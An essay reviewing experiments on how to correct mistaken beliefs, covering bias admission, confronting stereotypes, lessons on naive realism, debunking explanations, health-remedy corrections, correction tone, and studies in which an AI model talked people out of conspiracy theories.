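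After about six months, Vitriol and Moskowitz contacted 648 people from their first two experiments again, but only 183 replied. Those who had read the message admitted to more bias than those who hadn't, averaging 4.00 and 3.56 (d = 0.42). This difference lasted surprisingly long for a few paragraphs of text, especially as the researchers had debriefed everyone after the first session. But the two groups no longer differed reliably in how much they doubted the test.

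The experiments give fairly good evidence that people take the news of a bias better if they first hear that it is common and that they can control it. They don't show that this works better than blame, because the comparison group was not condemned and simply heard the same news without that reassurance. The researchers also did not measure behaviour.

### When a common bias seems acceptable

People may admit to a common bias more readily because they think it matters less. Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues found that people hold others less accountable for discrimination when they think implicit bias caused it. Vitriol and Moskowitz worry that people could excuse themselves in the same way. If almost everyone has a bias, one person's efforts to overcome it may seem pointless.

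According to Scaife and colleagues, Duguid and Thomas-Hunt (2015) found that people express more bias after learning that biased behaviour is widespread, unless they also hear a strong moral norm against it. People often judge what is acceptable by what others do. If the man with the remedy hears that everyone sees causes where there are none, he may feel that his reasoning about colds is good enough.

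The first two of the four experiments came from Vitriol's 2016 dissertation, *The (In)egalitarian Self*, which found a similar danger. White Americans who read credible information about the science of implicit bias became more aware of such bias, but the information also risked making them stereotype Black people more and think less of social science. Personal test results had no reliable direct effect on awareness, although people who felt worse after their result tended to see more bias in themselves.

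Vitriol and Moskowitz knew of this danger, and argued that a speaker should describe a bias as common but not acceptable. But in their first experiment, they told readers that unconscious racial bias was "quite normal" and never told them that it was wrong. They didn't measure stereotyping, so we can't tell from their results whether readers who admitted to more bias also cared less about it.

Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht reported in 2011 that messages against prejudice can increase it as well as reduce it. Scaife and colleagues cite this as evidence that criticism can provoke hostility. But they point out that the study concerned outside pressure to avoid prejudice, whereas blame can appeal to standards that people already hold. A manager who says "the company doesn't allow remarks like that" is applying outside pressure, while "I thought you believed in treating people fairly" appeals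 to the listener's own values. The second remark may hurt more, but the listener has less reason to feel bossed about.

### Confronting people about stereotypes

Other researchers have criticised people for something they had just done rather than for a test result. In this literature, "confrontation" covers a wide range of behaviour, which in *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model* (2019) includes shaking one's head at an offensive joke and asking a colleague to try to treat others fairly.

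Czopp, Monteith and Mark published the best-known experiments in 2006. White participants saw photographs of people with short descriptions and guessed something about each person. Some descriptions invited a stereotype. For instance, a Black man who "can be found behind bars" might be a criminal or a bartender. In a typed conversation, a critic then pointed out that the participant's answers about Black people were stereotypical, and the participant repeated the task with new examples.

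The researchers varied how hostile the criticism was and whether the critic was Black or white. Participants disliked being criticised, especially in a hostile way, and they thought worse of the critic and felt bad about themselves. But they gave fewer stereotypical answers afterwards than people who had not been criticised, regardless of the critic's tone or race. In the last experiment, they also reported less prejudiced attitudes.

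Monteith later wrote that people think less of someone who confronts them, but that this doesn't interfere with the reduction in bias. If so, advisers who judge a message by how much it offends may choose a polite remark that leaves a habit unchanged over an irritating one that would change it.

Wood, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, combined 91 results from 32 studies in which some people experienced or watched a confrontation and others did not. On average, confrontation reduced bias by a medium amount (g = 0.54). The effect varied with the outcome:

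- use or endorsement of stereotypes: a medium to large reduction;
- behaviour and intentions: a small to medium improvement;
- prejudiced beliefs, such as those that questionnaires on sexism measure: no significant change.

The last result is the most relevant to persuasion. In most of the studies, the researchers criticised people for using stereotypes, then counted how many they used in a similar task soon afterwards. Someone who has just been told that writing "criminal" was racist can avoid the word without changing any opinion. Similarly, the man with the remedy might stop mentioning it to a friend who scolds him but keep buying it.

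Some evidence suggests that reprimanding people for one stereotype can affect what they say about other groups. UCLA Anderson Review describes three studies in which white participants who were reprimanded for using a negative stereotype of Black people also expressed fewer biases about Latinx people and women. They may have changed how they think about people in general, or only become more careful about what they say.

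Most of the confrontations that Wood and colleagues reviewed pointed out the biased remark or explained the harm it does. Some went further, with warnings such as "people are not going to like you". Others were gentle. In a 2017 study by Lewis and Yoshimura, one critic admitted to sometimes doing the same thing without thinking, and was sure that the participant hadn't meant to. This comes close to excusing the participant. Apart from the type of bias measured, the features of the studies made little difference to the results. This agrees with the small gap between blame and excuse in Scaife's second experiment. But the confrontations were so similar that the review could have missed a difference between blaming people and excusing them.

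Most participants were young, white Americans, and most studies measured the effects immediately. Wood and colleagues therefore advise further research in real settings before anyone applies the findings.

### Criticism of a person's group

Howe, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expressing Dual Concern in Criticism for Wrongdoing* that when people hear moral criticism of a group they belong to, they ask themselves whether the critic cares about them, and reject the criticism if they think the critic doesn't.

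Liberals and conservatives are often too pessimistic about how their opponents think they should be treated. In a preliminary study, 150 liberals agreed that conservatives were hurting America. Given a choice of two statements, 87% of these liberals chose the one saying that people should care for conservatives and hear their concerns, but conservatives guessed that only 41% would. Of the 87 conservatives who said that liberals were hurting America, 84% chose the same statement about liberals, while liberals had guessed 35%.

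The researchers then tested whether critics could persuade people by making their concern explicit. In the first main experiment, 219 people who did paid online tasks read a statement in which someone in the technology industry accused workers like them of rushing through surveys and doing bad work, and called for tighter regulation. One group read only this. For a second group, the critic added that he or she liked the workers a lot. For a third, the critic expressed concern for the workers, complaining that the people who set the tasks often gave confusing instructions and didn't even thank them.

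| What the workers read | Agreement with the criticism (1 to 7) | Belief that the critic cared about workers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | 3.28 | 2.82 |
| Criticism and a compliment | 3.41 | 2.74 |
| Criticism and concern | 3.92 | 4.11 |

Expressing concern raised agreement by almost half a standard deviation, while the compliment had no significant effect. But even among the workers who read the most persuasive version, average agreement was slightly below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they were less opposed to the criticism but on average didn't accept it.

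The version with concern was also fairer, since it criticised both sides. Workers may have agreed more because they thought it gave a truer picture, not because they felt the critic cared. The researchers partly addressed this in a later experiment, where the critic mentioned harm that a third party had done to the criticised group, and concern still made people more receptive. In another experiment, American liberals and conservatives read criticism of their own side by a politically independent chief executive. *How can you convince a racist uncle or homophobic coworker to change* (Warren, 2023) reports that those who also read an expression of concern were 6.6% more likely to agree and 7.1% more likely to shop with the company. Warren, one of the researchers, thinks the concern can be about something unrelated, such as a new tax law.

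These critics told people that their group was doing harm and had to change, without excusing anyone or mentioning a cognitive bias. So a speaker who wants to avoid resentment can keep the criticism and show concern for the listener's own problems, instead of saying "it's not your fault". The friend could tell the man that he shouldn't recommend the remedy to his family, but also say how miserable it must be to have four colds in a year and offer to help him find something that works.

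A 2021 study by Rösler and colleagues, which Howe and colleagues cite, gives some support to the usual advice. It compared criticism of a group's morality with criticism of its competence. People who heard the moral criticism were more likely to think the critic had bad intentions, and this weakened their motivation to change. A bias explanation resembles criticism of competence more than criticism of morality, so it might have the same advantage. But it differs from calling a group incompetent, because it says that the group's members share a bias with everyone else.

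Speakers can't fully control whether listeners hear a moral criticism. Howe and colleagues also cite Minson and Monin's finding that meat eaters often wrongly believe vegetarians consider them immoral. The vegetarians may not have mentioned morality. In Scaife's experiment, 23 of the excused students felt blamed by a speaker who had just told them they were blameless.

### People who reject the standard

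The people a persuader most wants to reach often don't share the persuader's standards. Kroeper notes in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire* that confrontation has reduced stereotyping and prejudice even among highly prejudiced people who reject egalitarian values. But all of these experiments took place where most people disapproved of prejudice. Participants who disagreed with the critic could still see that the critic's view was the respectable one, and might have gone along with it for that reason. They would be much less likely to do so among friends who all enjoyed racist jokes.

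Monteith and colleagues proposed in 2022 that confrontation reduces bias only if the people confronted accept that they behaved in a biased way. Wood and colleagues observe that nobody has tested this directly. If the theory is right, criticism will often fail when the speaker and listener disagree about whether there was a mistake, as the man and his friend do.

Even people who care about fairness differ in how ready they are to hear criticism. In a 2017 study by Howell and colleagues, people assigned to take the association test were more defensive about a biased result than people who had chosen to take it. Defensive participants were unlikely to intend to change, and those who felt worst about their results were the most willing to work on their bias. Scaife and colleagues conclude that feeling bad may motivate people, but only if they are receptive enough to take the result seriously.

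None of these experiments compares a bias explanation with moral condemnation among people who reject the speaker's view. To make that comparison, researchers could recruit people who believe in a cold remedy, give all of them the same evidence from the trials, and randomly assign each person to one of four additions:

| | No blame | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of bias | Nothing further | "It was irresponsible to recommend it without checking." |
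| Bias mentioned | "People tend to remember the colds that went quickly." | "People tend to remember the colds that went quickly, and it was irresponsible to recommend it without checking." |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of blame, and comparing the rows would show the effect of mentioning a bias. Scaife's second experiment used only the bottom row, with an explicit excuse in place of silence about blame. The third compared the bottom right cell with a group that had heard no criticism. In the new experiment, the researchers would also have to ask participants how likely they thought it was that the remedy worked, immediately and some months later, and find out whether they had bought it again.

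## Experiments that teach people about a bias or the origin of their belief

The friend could also teach the man about a bias in general terms, or explain how a belief like his comes about, without blaming or excusing him. Researchers have tried both, and several of them chose much more bitter disagreements than one about a cold remedy.

### A lesson about naive realism in Israel

In *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014) tested whether Israelis would listen more readily to the other side after learning about naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. In two experiments with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens, they randomly assigned participants to read a text about naive realism or a neutral text, then measured how open participants were to the other side's account of the conflict.

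The lesson made hawks, who favour a hard line in the conflict, report more openness, but it had no such effect on doves. Both Jewish and Palestinian hawks responded, which makes the result more convincing.

Hawks who read the lesson in the third experiment were also better than doves at recognising the bias in themselves. This is surprising, because people are usually reluctant to admit to a bias. Nasie and colleagues suggest that this self-recognition may explain why the lesson affected only hawks. But hawks also started out more resistant to the other side's account, so the lesson may have affected only them because they had more room to change.

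Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin stress in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that the text described the bias without directly mentioning the rival group or the conflict. But according to López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of the Psychological Bias of Naïve Realism Can Increase Acceptance of Cultural Differences*, the text also used an example to show readers that naive realism makes conflicts worse. In the first experiment the example was a quarrelling married couple. In the second it was Northern Ireland, where Protestants and Catholics each saw their own violence as defensive and the other side's as cruel. Few Palestinian citizens of Israel could have missed the parallel with their own conflict, and the example may have influenced them more than the explanation of the bias did.

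In these experiments, people could become more open without changing their beliefs. The second experiment's questions, which López-Rodríguez and colleagues later adapted, were about how willing people were to watch films presenting the other side's view, to meet someone from that side and hear it in person, and to receive information from foreign sources. A hawk could agree to all three and still think the other side entirely wrong. Hawks who listen might eventually change their minds, but the researchers did not follow them to find out.

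### The same lesson in Spain

López-Rodríguez and colleagues, who included Halperin, removed the examples to test whether describing the bias would be enough. They ran the experiment in Almería, a province in south-eastern Spain where about a fifth of residents are foreign nationals. Vox, a far-right party opposed to much immigration, had recently won 17% of the vote there. Moroccans are the province's largest and most stigmatised immigrant group.

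Participants read a paragraph describing naive realism as a general human tendency, then wrote down its three main ideas. The comparison group read nothing in the first two experiments and a paragraph about enthusiasm at work in the third.

Everyone then answered questions about Moroccans. Some questions measured openness to hearing the Moroccan view of integration, and others measured acceptance of cultural differences, for instance by asking whether it irritated people to hear Moroccans speak their own language. The researchers also ran a fourth experiment like the third. The table gives the effect sizes, with a star marking statistically significant results.

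| Experiment | Participants | Acceptance of cultural differences | Openness to the Moroccan view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.26* | 0.23 |
| 2 | 234 | 0.17 | 0.32* |
| 3 | 373 | 0.34* | 0.05 |
| 4 | 331 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Combined | 1,175 | 0.23* | 0.17* |

Both combined effects are small. A randomly chosen person who had read the lesson would be more accepting than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the lesson did nothing. Still, the lesson is only a paragraph and takes under a minute to read.

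The lesson directly affected acceptance in the first and third experiments and openness in the second. The researchers also report indirect effects on acceptance. In the second, readers with medium or high prejudice became more open, and more open people tended to be more accepting. In the third, readers rated themselves slightly less favorably relative to other people (2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.15), and people with a less inflated view of themselves tended to be more accepting.

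An indirect effect of this kind depends on the assumption that openness makes people more accepting. But people who already accept Moroccan customs might be more willing to hear about them. The researchers measured everything in one session, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart, and they warn readers about this.

The experiments in Spain only weakly supported the Israeli finding that the lesson worked best on people with the most hardline views. In the second experiment, the lesson raised openness by half a point among very prejudiced participants and by almost nothing among the least prejudiced. The third experiment showed no such pattern. When the researchers pooled all the experiments that had measured prejudice, the difference in the lesson's effect between more and less prejudiced participants was too small to distinguish from chance.

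Another problem is that the researchers dropped people who read the lesson too quickly or wrote invalid summaries of it. In the first two experiments, the comparison group had nothing to read, so nobody in it could be dropped for these reasons. By the end of the second experiment, only 85 people remained in the lesson group, compared with 149 in the comparison group. The 85 were presumably more careful readers than average, and careful readers may be more tolerant to begin with. The two groups did not differ significantly in prejudice before the lesson, which is some reassurance, but the researchers didn't measure this in the first experiment. They also didn't register their plans in advance.

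Readers may also have guessed from the paragraph how they were expected to answer. It called naive realists "unilateral and simplistic" and warned that they miss chances for progress, so someone who had just read it might not want to admit that Moroccan clothing puzzles them. The researchers reduced this risk in the third experiment by presenting the lesson and the questions about Moroccans as separate studies, and that experiment found the largest effect on acceptance.

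### Listening and judging fairly

The participants in these experiments said they would listen or expressed slightly more tolerance, but none had to correct a judgement that a bias had already distorted. Frantz gave people that harder task in three experiments on conflicts between individuals.

In the first study, participants assumed that their view of a conflict was fair and unaffected by their likes and dislikes. They thought people who disagreed with them were unfair and biased. In the second, Frantz led participants to favour the person they liked better, but they still reported that liking hadn't influenced them. In the third, Frantz explained this liking bias to participants and asked them to correct for it. They failed to, even though it was very clear what Frantz wanted.

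This failure is easy to understand. Suppose a woman hears about a quarrel between two colleagues and decides that the one she likes is 30% to blame. To correct her estimate, she has to know that her liking for that colleague affected it, and by roughly how much. Because of the introspection illusion, she can't learn this by examining her own thoughts. She can agree to hear the other colleague's story without knowing any of this.

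So the results from Israel and Spain don't really conflict with Frantz's. Together they suggest that a friend who teaches someone about a bias should then give them something specific to do, such as reading a trial, rather than expect them to adjust their belief on their own.

*A brief intervention teaching false polarization and naïve realism* (2024) describes a later, more personal version of the lesson. Participants watched a short video about naive realism and about people's habit of overestimating how far apart political camps are. An interactive exercise then showed them that they had just done this themselves. Afterwards, they thought politics was less polarised. The lesson may have worked partly as an ordinary correction, because telling people that they exaggerate a gap also tells them that it is smaller than they thought.

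PsyPost reports that after a brief training in metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, left-wing German voters became less hostile to the far-right AfD, and right-wing voters became less hostile to the left-wing party they were asked about. One of the researchers, Moritz, had expected attitudes to the AfD to change less than attitudes to the Greens, because many Germans treat the AfD as unacceptable. Less hostility is valuable, but voters may still disagree with a party as much as before.

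Results from a related method have failed to replicate. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became less extreme after they tried to explain how a policy would work, apparently because they noticed how little they knew about it. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 people. None of the key effects was statistically significant. This method shows people their ignorance rather than a bias, but both approaches are meant to make people hold their opinions less firmly by revealing a flaw in their own thinking.

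### When an explanation undermines a belief

Unlike a lesson about naive realism, a debunking argument tells people where a particular belief came from. Philosophers have argued at length about when such an argument should reduce confidence in the belief. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020) investigated when ordinary people think it should.

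In most of the five experiments, American participants read about a man called Michael who learns a scientific fact about one of his beliefs. The belief concerned science (e.g. germs cause some diseases), religion (e.g. there is a God) or morality (e.g. killing animals for food is wrong). Participants then rated whether Michael should become more or less confident in the belief, from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more).

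In the first experiment, with 173 participants, Michael learned from a brain scan that a certain region was active when he expressed his belief. Some participants read that activity there usually goes with true beliefs, and others that it usually goes with false ones. A third group read only that the region is active when people think about that kind of subject, which has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In the second experiment, with 107 participants, the researchers varied whether the region was working normally or abnormally. The third, with 258 participants, used explanations from genetics, childhood development and cognitive psychology as well as brain science.

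| Experiment | What Michael learned about the source of his belief | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It usually produces true beliefs | 1.36 |
| 1 | It is active for beliefs on this subject | 0.83 |
| 1 | It usually produces false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | It is working normally | 0.75 |
| 2 | It is working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 3 | It is a normal process | 0.34 |
| 3 | It is an abnormal process | −0.17 |
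| 4 | It is doing what it evolved to do | 0.39 |
| 4 | It is defective | −0.45 |

The first experiment shows that people follow the basic logic of debunking, except that participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in a moral belief, even if it came from a brain region linked to false beliefs.

Plunkett and colleagues had expected people to ignore the neutral explanation or take it as a reason for doubt, but participants thought it should make Michael more confident. The second experiment suggests this was because they assumed the region was working properly and took that as a sign that the beliefs it produced were true. They assumed this even though the researchers had stated that activity in the region was unrelated to whether the belief was true.

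Abnormality had less influence. In the second and third experiments, participants thought an abnormal cause should leave Michael's confidence roughly unchanged. Only participants in the fourth experiment thought it should lower his confidence.

That experiment also separated two meanings of "normal", common and working properly. The 196 participants read that Michael, who believes in God, showed a pattern of brain activity linked to religious belief. The researchers told some that most people have this pattern and others that only a minority do. Independently, they told some that it came from a brain system doing what it evolved to do and others that it came from a defect. Whether the system was working properly made a difference, but how common the pattern was did not.

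These studies have limits. Participants mostly gave advice to an imaginary man, although in the third experiment they also said how the explanation would affect their own confidence, and the pattern was similar. The explanations relied on invented details, such as a mutated "acfga2" gene. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers excluded about half the participants, many of them for misreading the story, but the main results were the same with everyone included.

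### The trouble with "everyone's mind does this"

The findings of Plunkett and colleagues suggest a drawback to describing a bias as something everyone shares. If the man with the cold remedy hears "everyone's mind does this" as "your mind is working as it should", he may count it in favour of his belief. The title of James Stephen Brown's post, *Cognitive Bias is A Feature Not a Bug*, could give a reader that impression.

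A speaker can't avoid this by claiming that the man's mind has gone wrong, because it probably hasn't. *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience* (2011) proposes that belief in quack cures comes from the normal working of the system that connects causes with effects.

Besides being untrue, such a claim might meet resistance, because at least some people find reasons to doubt a diagnosis that makes their own belief look like a malfunction. In their fifth experiment, Plunkett and colleagues told 539 people to suppose that scientists had found a brain-based explanation for belief in God or for atheism. They then asked, for example, whether schools should teach the finding and whether it should be replicated before being accepted. Atheists trusted an explanation of atheism less if it involved an abnormality, but trusted an explanation of belief in God more if it did. Religious participants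 leaned the same way, but so slightly that it could have been chance.

So a gentle explanation may give people no reason to doubt their belief, but they may reject the reason that a harsh one gives. Two things make this dilemma less severe than it looks.

First, describing the mistake as common did no harm by itself in the fourth experiment. The speaker can say that nearly everyone makes the mistake, as long as the listener doesn't conclude that the mental process behind it gives the right answer.

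Second, a bias lesson normally teaches that the process leads to errors, and participants in the first experiment did think that an unreliable source should lower confidence. Most cognitive biases are both normal and unreliable, but no experiment in the series described a process that was both. In the closest case, some participants in the third experiment read that people are more likely to hold Michael's belief if they show "cognitive biases in lexical processing". But the researchers also called this processing abnormal, so the result can't show how people respond to a bias that everyone has.

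An optical illusion suggests how the two ideas can fit together. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to people with perfect eyesight. Hardly anyone believes it is bent, because people know that light changes direction at the surface and they can pull the stick out to check. Similarly, someone could explain to the man with the remedy that looking for causes usually serves people well, but that it fails with colds because they end whether or not anyone treats them. He could then look at what happened to people who took nothing. This explanation is still friendly, but it depends on facts about colds as well as about minds.

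### Showing buyers why a useless remedy seems to work

MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker (2018) tried something close to this in *Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies*. They wanted to counter the illusion of causality, the belief that one event caused another when the two are unrelated. Their example, taking vitamin C for a cold, is much like the man's remedy.

The researchers gave 245 students in Perth five Australian dollars each and let them bid for a tube of multivitamin tablets. The students could keep whatever they didn't spend, so a low bid suggested they really didn't want the tablets. Before bidding, each student read one of six messages. The comparison group read a statement, based on one by a US health agency, that there was too little evidence to recommend multivitamins or to advise against them. The table shows how the other groups' bids differed from that group's average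 of $1.99, adjusted for students' general attitudes to supplements.

| What the students read | Difference in bid |
|---|---|
| The cautious statement, and that countless people have felt better after taking multivitamins | −5 cents |
| The cautious statement, and that 3 out of 4 people who took multivitamins felt a benefit | +45 cents |
| That 3 out of 4 felt a benefit with multivitamins and 3 out of 4 with a sugar pill, so multivitamins don't work | −33 cents |
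| The same, and that most modern diets already contain enough vitamins | −62 cents |
| That 3 out of 4 felt a benefit with multivitamins but only 1 out of 4 with a sugar pill, so multivitamins work | +47 cents |

Only the drop of 62 cents was statistically significant. Before adjustment for attitudes, that group's bids were 23% below the comparison group's. MacFarlane and colleagues conclude that buyers may need both the full figures and an alternative explanation.

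The evidence that both are needed is weak. The two groups that saw the sugar-pill comparison and learned that multivitamins don't work differed by only 29 cents, which could easily be chance. No group read the point about diet without the figures, so the explanation might have worked by itself, as Matthew Warren noted in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, though he thought this unlikely.

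The experiment also doesn't compare the full message with a plain refutation of equal strength. The comparison group read that the evidence was insufficient, while the students who saw the complete figures also read that multivitamins clearly had no benefit. This firmer verdict may have caused some of the fall in bids. To isolate the effect of the figures, the researchers would have needed a group that read the firmer verdict without them.

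The researchers aimed to counter people's tendency to mistake coincidences for causes, but they never told the students about this bias. Among the friend's possible replies, their message counts as a correction, with figures chosen to prevent a particular error. Its success is evidence that good corrections work, but it doesn't show whether teaching people about a bias does.

That may be why the students learned little that they could use elsewhere. In a second auction, they bid on two packets of gummy sweets, one with added vitamins, and none of the messages changed how much extra they would pay for the vitamins. They also read about an invented nausea drug that had helped four out of five people who took it. The right response was that nobody could judge the drug without knowing how people who hadn't taken it fared. Students who had seen the full figures for multivitamins were no better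 at noticing this than students who had seen partial figures or none. Yet they rated comparisons with a sugar pill as more important when researchers asked directly, so they had apparently accepted the principle without noticing when it applied. In a 2013 experiment by Barberia and colleagues, a class did reduce the illusion of causality among students, but it lasted 80 minutes.

MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker (2020), in *Countering demand for ineffective health remedies*, repeated the main test with new participants. The effect was borderline significant among 179 Americans who made imaginary bids online, and significant among 198 students who bid real money. The researchers combined these results with an earlier online sample and estimated that the figures and explanation cut bids by 22%, almost the same as before. A warning that multivitamins could damage health cut bids by 32%, and both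 messages together cut them by 50%. The man might likewise care more about a side effect of his herb than about an explanation of why it seemed to work.

A third experiment comes closer to explaining the illusion itself to participants. In *Refuting Spurious COVID-19 Treatment Claims Reduces Demand and Misinformation Sharing* (2021), MacFarlane, Tay and colleagues showed American adults a false article in which an invented doctor claimed to have seen patients' symptoms vanish after large doses of vitamin E. Some participants then read a tentative refutation that said there was no conclusive evidence for the claim. Others read a fuller one that pointed out that most people recover without supplements and explained how the article had misled readers.

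The tentative refutation reduced what people would pay for vitamin E by 18%, and the fuller one by 25%. The two refutations differed more in their effect on people's willingness to like or share a post promoting the vitamin, which fell by 29% and 55%. However, the fuller refutation also revealed that the supposed doctor had no medical degree, listed the risks of high doses and criticised the article's emotional appeals. Any of these could have produced the extra effect, and exposing a fraud is very different from telling people that their mistake is nobody's fault.

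## Experiments on the tone and content of corrections

Even if the friend knew every fact about the cold remedy, he would still have to decide how to present them. He could be kind, blunt or rude, and say a lot or a little. The advice to explain mistakes by bias assumes that such choices affect whether the man changes his mind. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing the manner of a correction while keeping its evidence the same, and by removing the evidence.

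### Insults and sympathy

In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed 610 people an imitation Twitter feed in which someone had posted a meme claiming that pasteurisation, which uses heat to kill germs, destroys the nutrients in raw milk. One group saw the meme without replies. The other three also saw two users reply that pasteurisation does not affect the nutrients and keeps people from getting sick, with links to US health agencies.

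The facts were the same in all three groups, but the tone differed. The neutral replies gave only the facts. In the sympathetic version, one user said that the subject could be "super confusing", and the other called the meme's claim a scary thought and admitted they had only just learned the truth. In the insulting version, the users called the poster an idiot and told them not to be stupid.

Compared with people who saw only the meme, those who saw any of the corrections believed less strongly that raw milk is more nutritious. They were also less likely to think raw milk is safe, a related mistaken belief that the meme hadn't mentioned. The researchers found no difference between the three tones in their effect on either belief.

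The sympathetic replies come close to excusing the mistake, because they imply that anyone could have been confused. The insulting replies attack the poster's intelligence rather than morals, so the experiment does not test moral condemnation. But it does compare excusing a mistake with ridiculing it while holding the evidence constant, which few experiments have done.

The participants, though, were bystanders who watched a user insult a stranger. They also had little reason to feel strongly about milk, which isn't a political subject for most people, and they found the insults only moderately rude. With about 150 people in each group, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation or more, so they may have missed a smaller effect of tone.

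One drawback of rudeness was that people who saw the insulting replies also thought the original post was ruder, although its wording was the same in every group. Bode and colleagues warn that an insulting tone might also make people lose interest in the subject, which they didn't measure. A speaker can apparently be rude and still convince bystanders of the facts, but the experiment doesn't show whether rudeness makes a second conversation less likely.

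### Hesitant and blunt corrections

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, studied the people who had made the mistake. They showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 real headlines, half of them from false stories, and asked which ones they would share on social media. The 1,589 people who said they would share a false story then imagined receiving a public comment on their post.

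The researchers varied the comment's tone and the reason it gave. The tone was either blunt, saying that the story was definitely not true, or hesitant, saying that it might not be. The reason was either brief, that the fact-checking site Snopes called the headline false, or longer, that according to Snopes the headline came from a website that makes up stories on purpose.

Participants found the hesitant comments more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of the person who wrote them. But they were no more likely to say they would reply to a hesitant comment, and they did not report a bigger change in how accurate they thought the story was. When other people rated the replies, those to hesitant comments were not reliably more accepting or less resistant. The length of the reason made no clear difference either.

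Martel and colleagues measured both how much a message offends people and how much it persuades them, which few studies do. The gentler wording offended people less, but there was no evidence that it persuaded them more. Because many of the estimates were imprecise, the researchers caution that this result does not show that style has no effect.

The hesitant comment was both more polite and less certain than the blunt one. A commenter who says "I'm not sure about this" gives the reader less reason to think the story false, so the doubt could have cancelled out any benefit from the politeness. The friend of the man with the remedy doesn't face this trade-off, since he can be both kind and sure of his facts.

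The longer reason gave little detail, and participants did not find it more informative than the brief one, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether a fuller explanation would have worked better. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that received no comment. On average, participants said the story now seemed a little less accurate than they had first thought (3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no change), but some of them might have come to doubt it without a comment.

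### Conversations with conspiracy believers

A two-sentence comment can include little evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested what happens when people receive a lot of evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what had convinced them. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo summed up the theory in a sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The AI then received their reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

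Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the comparison group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In both experiments, those who had discussed their theory lost about 20% of their initial confidence in it. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not faded noticeably. Even people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world became less sure of it, though by only about six points.

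Many psychologists had expected facts to fail with people who believe conspiracy theories. They thought these theories satisfy a need for control, certainty or a feeling of being special, so believers ignore evidence against them. If so, a persuader would have to address the need first. The AI mostly gave evidence and offered other explanations for the events that had impressed people, and made little attempt to satisfy any need. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

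In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers of errors in the published figures while it evaluated a corrected analysis. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a programming mistake had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The differences of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

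Brendan Nyhan, who first reported the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the main result twice. Costello and his co-authors also saw it again when they investigated what made the conversations work.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The AI in these conversations was polite, patient and well informed, and participants knew they were talking to a machine. Any of this might have persuaded them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) therefore randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the conversation. Two versions changed only how belief was measured, which made no clear difference. The table shows the other six.

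| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Information only | They told the AI to inform people, not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short | They told the AI to keep its messages as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Open about its aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | They told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
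| No evidence | They told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. An earlier version of *Just the facts* called this condition's result a null effect. In the later figures, belief fell a little, but this experiment had no comparison group that discussed something else, so the AI's messages may not have caused all of the fall. In a second experiment, people who chatted about unrelated subjects lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

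The information-only version is the most useful for judging whether the AI's manner matters. Costello and colleagues had another AI model rate how much each conversation relied on various persuasive strategies. Compared with the standard version, the AI in the information-only version made much less effort to build rapport or find common ground (1.4 standard deviations less), but it used about as much evidence, and belief fell by about the same amount. People also changed their minds more when the AI relied more on evidence and credible sources, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear link with change.

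The AI had the same instructions in the debate version as in the standard version, and only the participants heard that they would be in a debate. So the result shows that people can change their minds when they expect an argument, but not that they would if the AI were rude.

The researchers could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. If warmth had added three points to the ten or so that evidence produced, they would probably have missed it. They conclude that a large effect doesn't require warmth, but warmth might still help a little.

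### Whether the version without evidence tested a bias explanation

The version without evidence isn't proof that psychological explanations don't persuade. The researchers told the AI to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but they didn't ask it to discuss cognitive bias or to explain why people believe such things. They also prohibited it from using rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other persuasion based on reasons.

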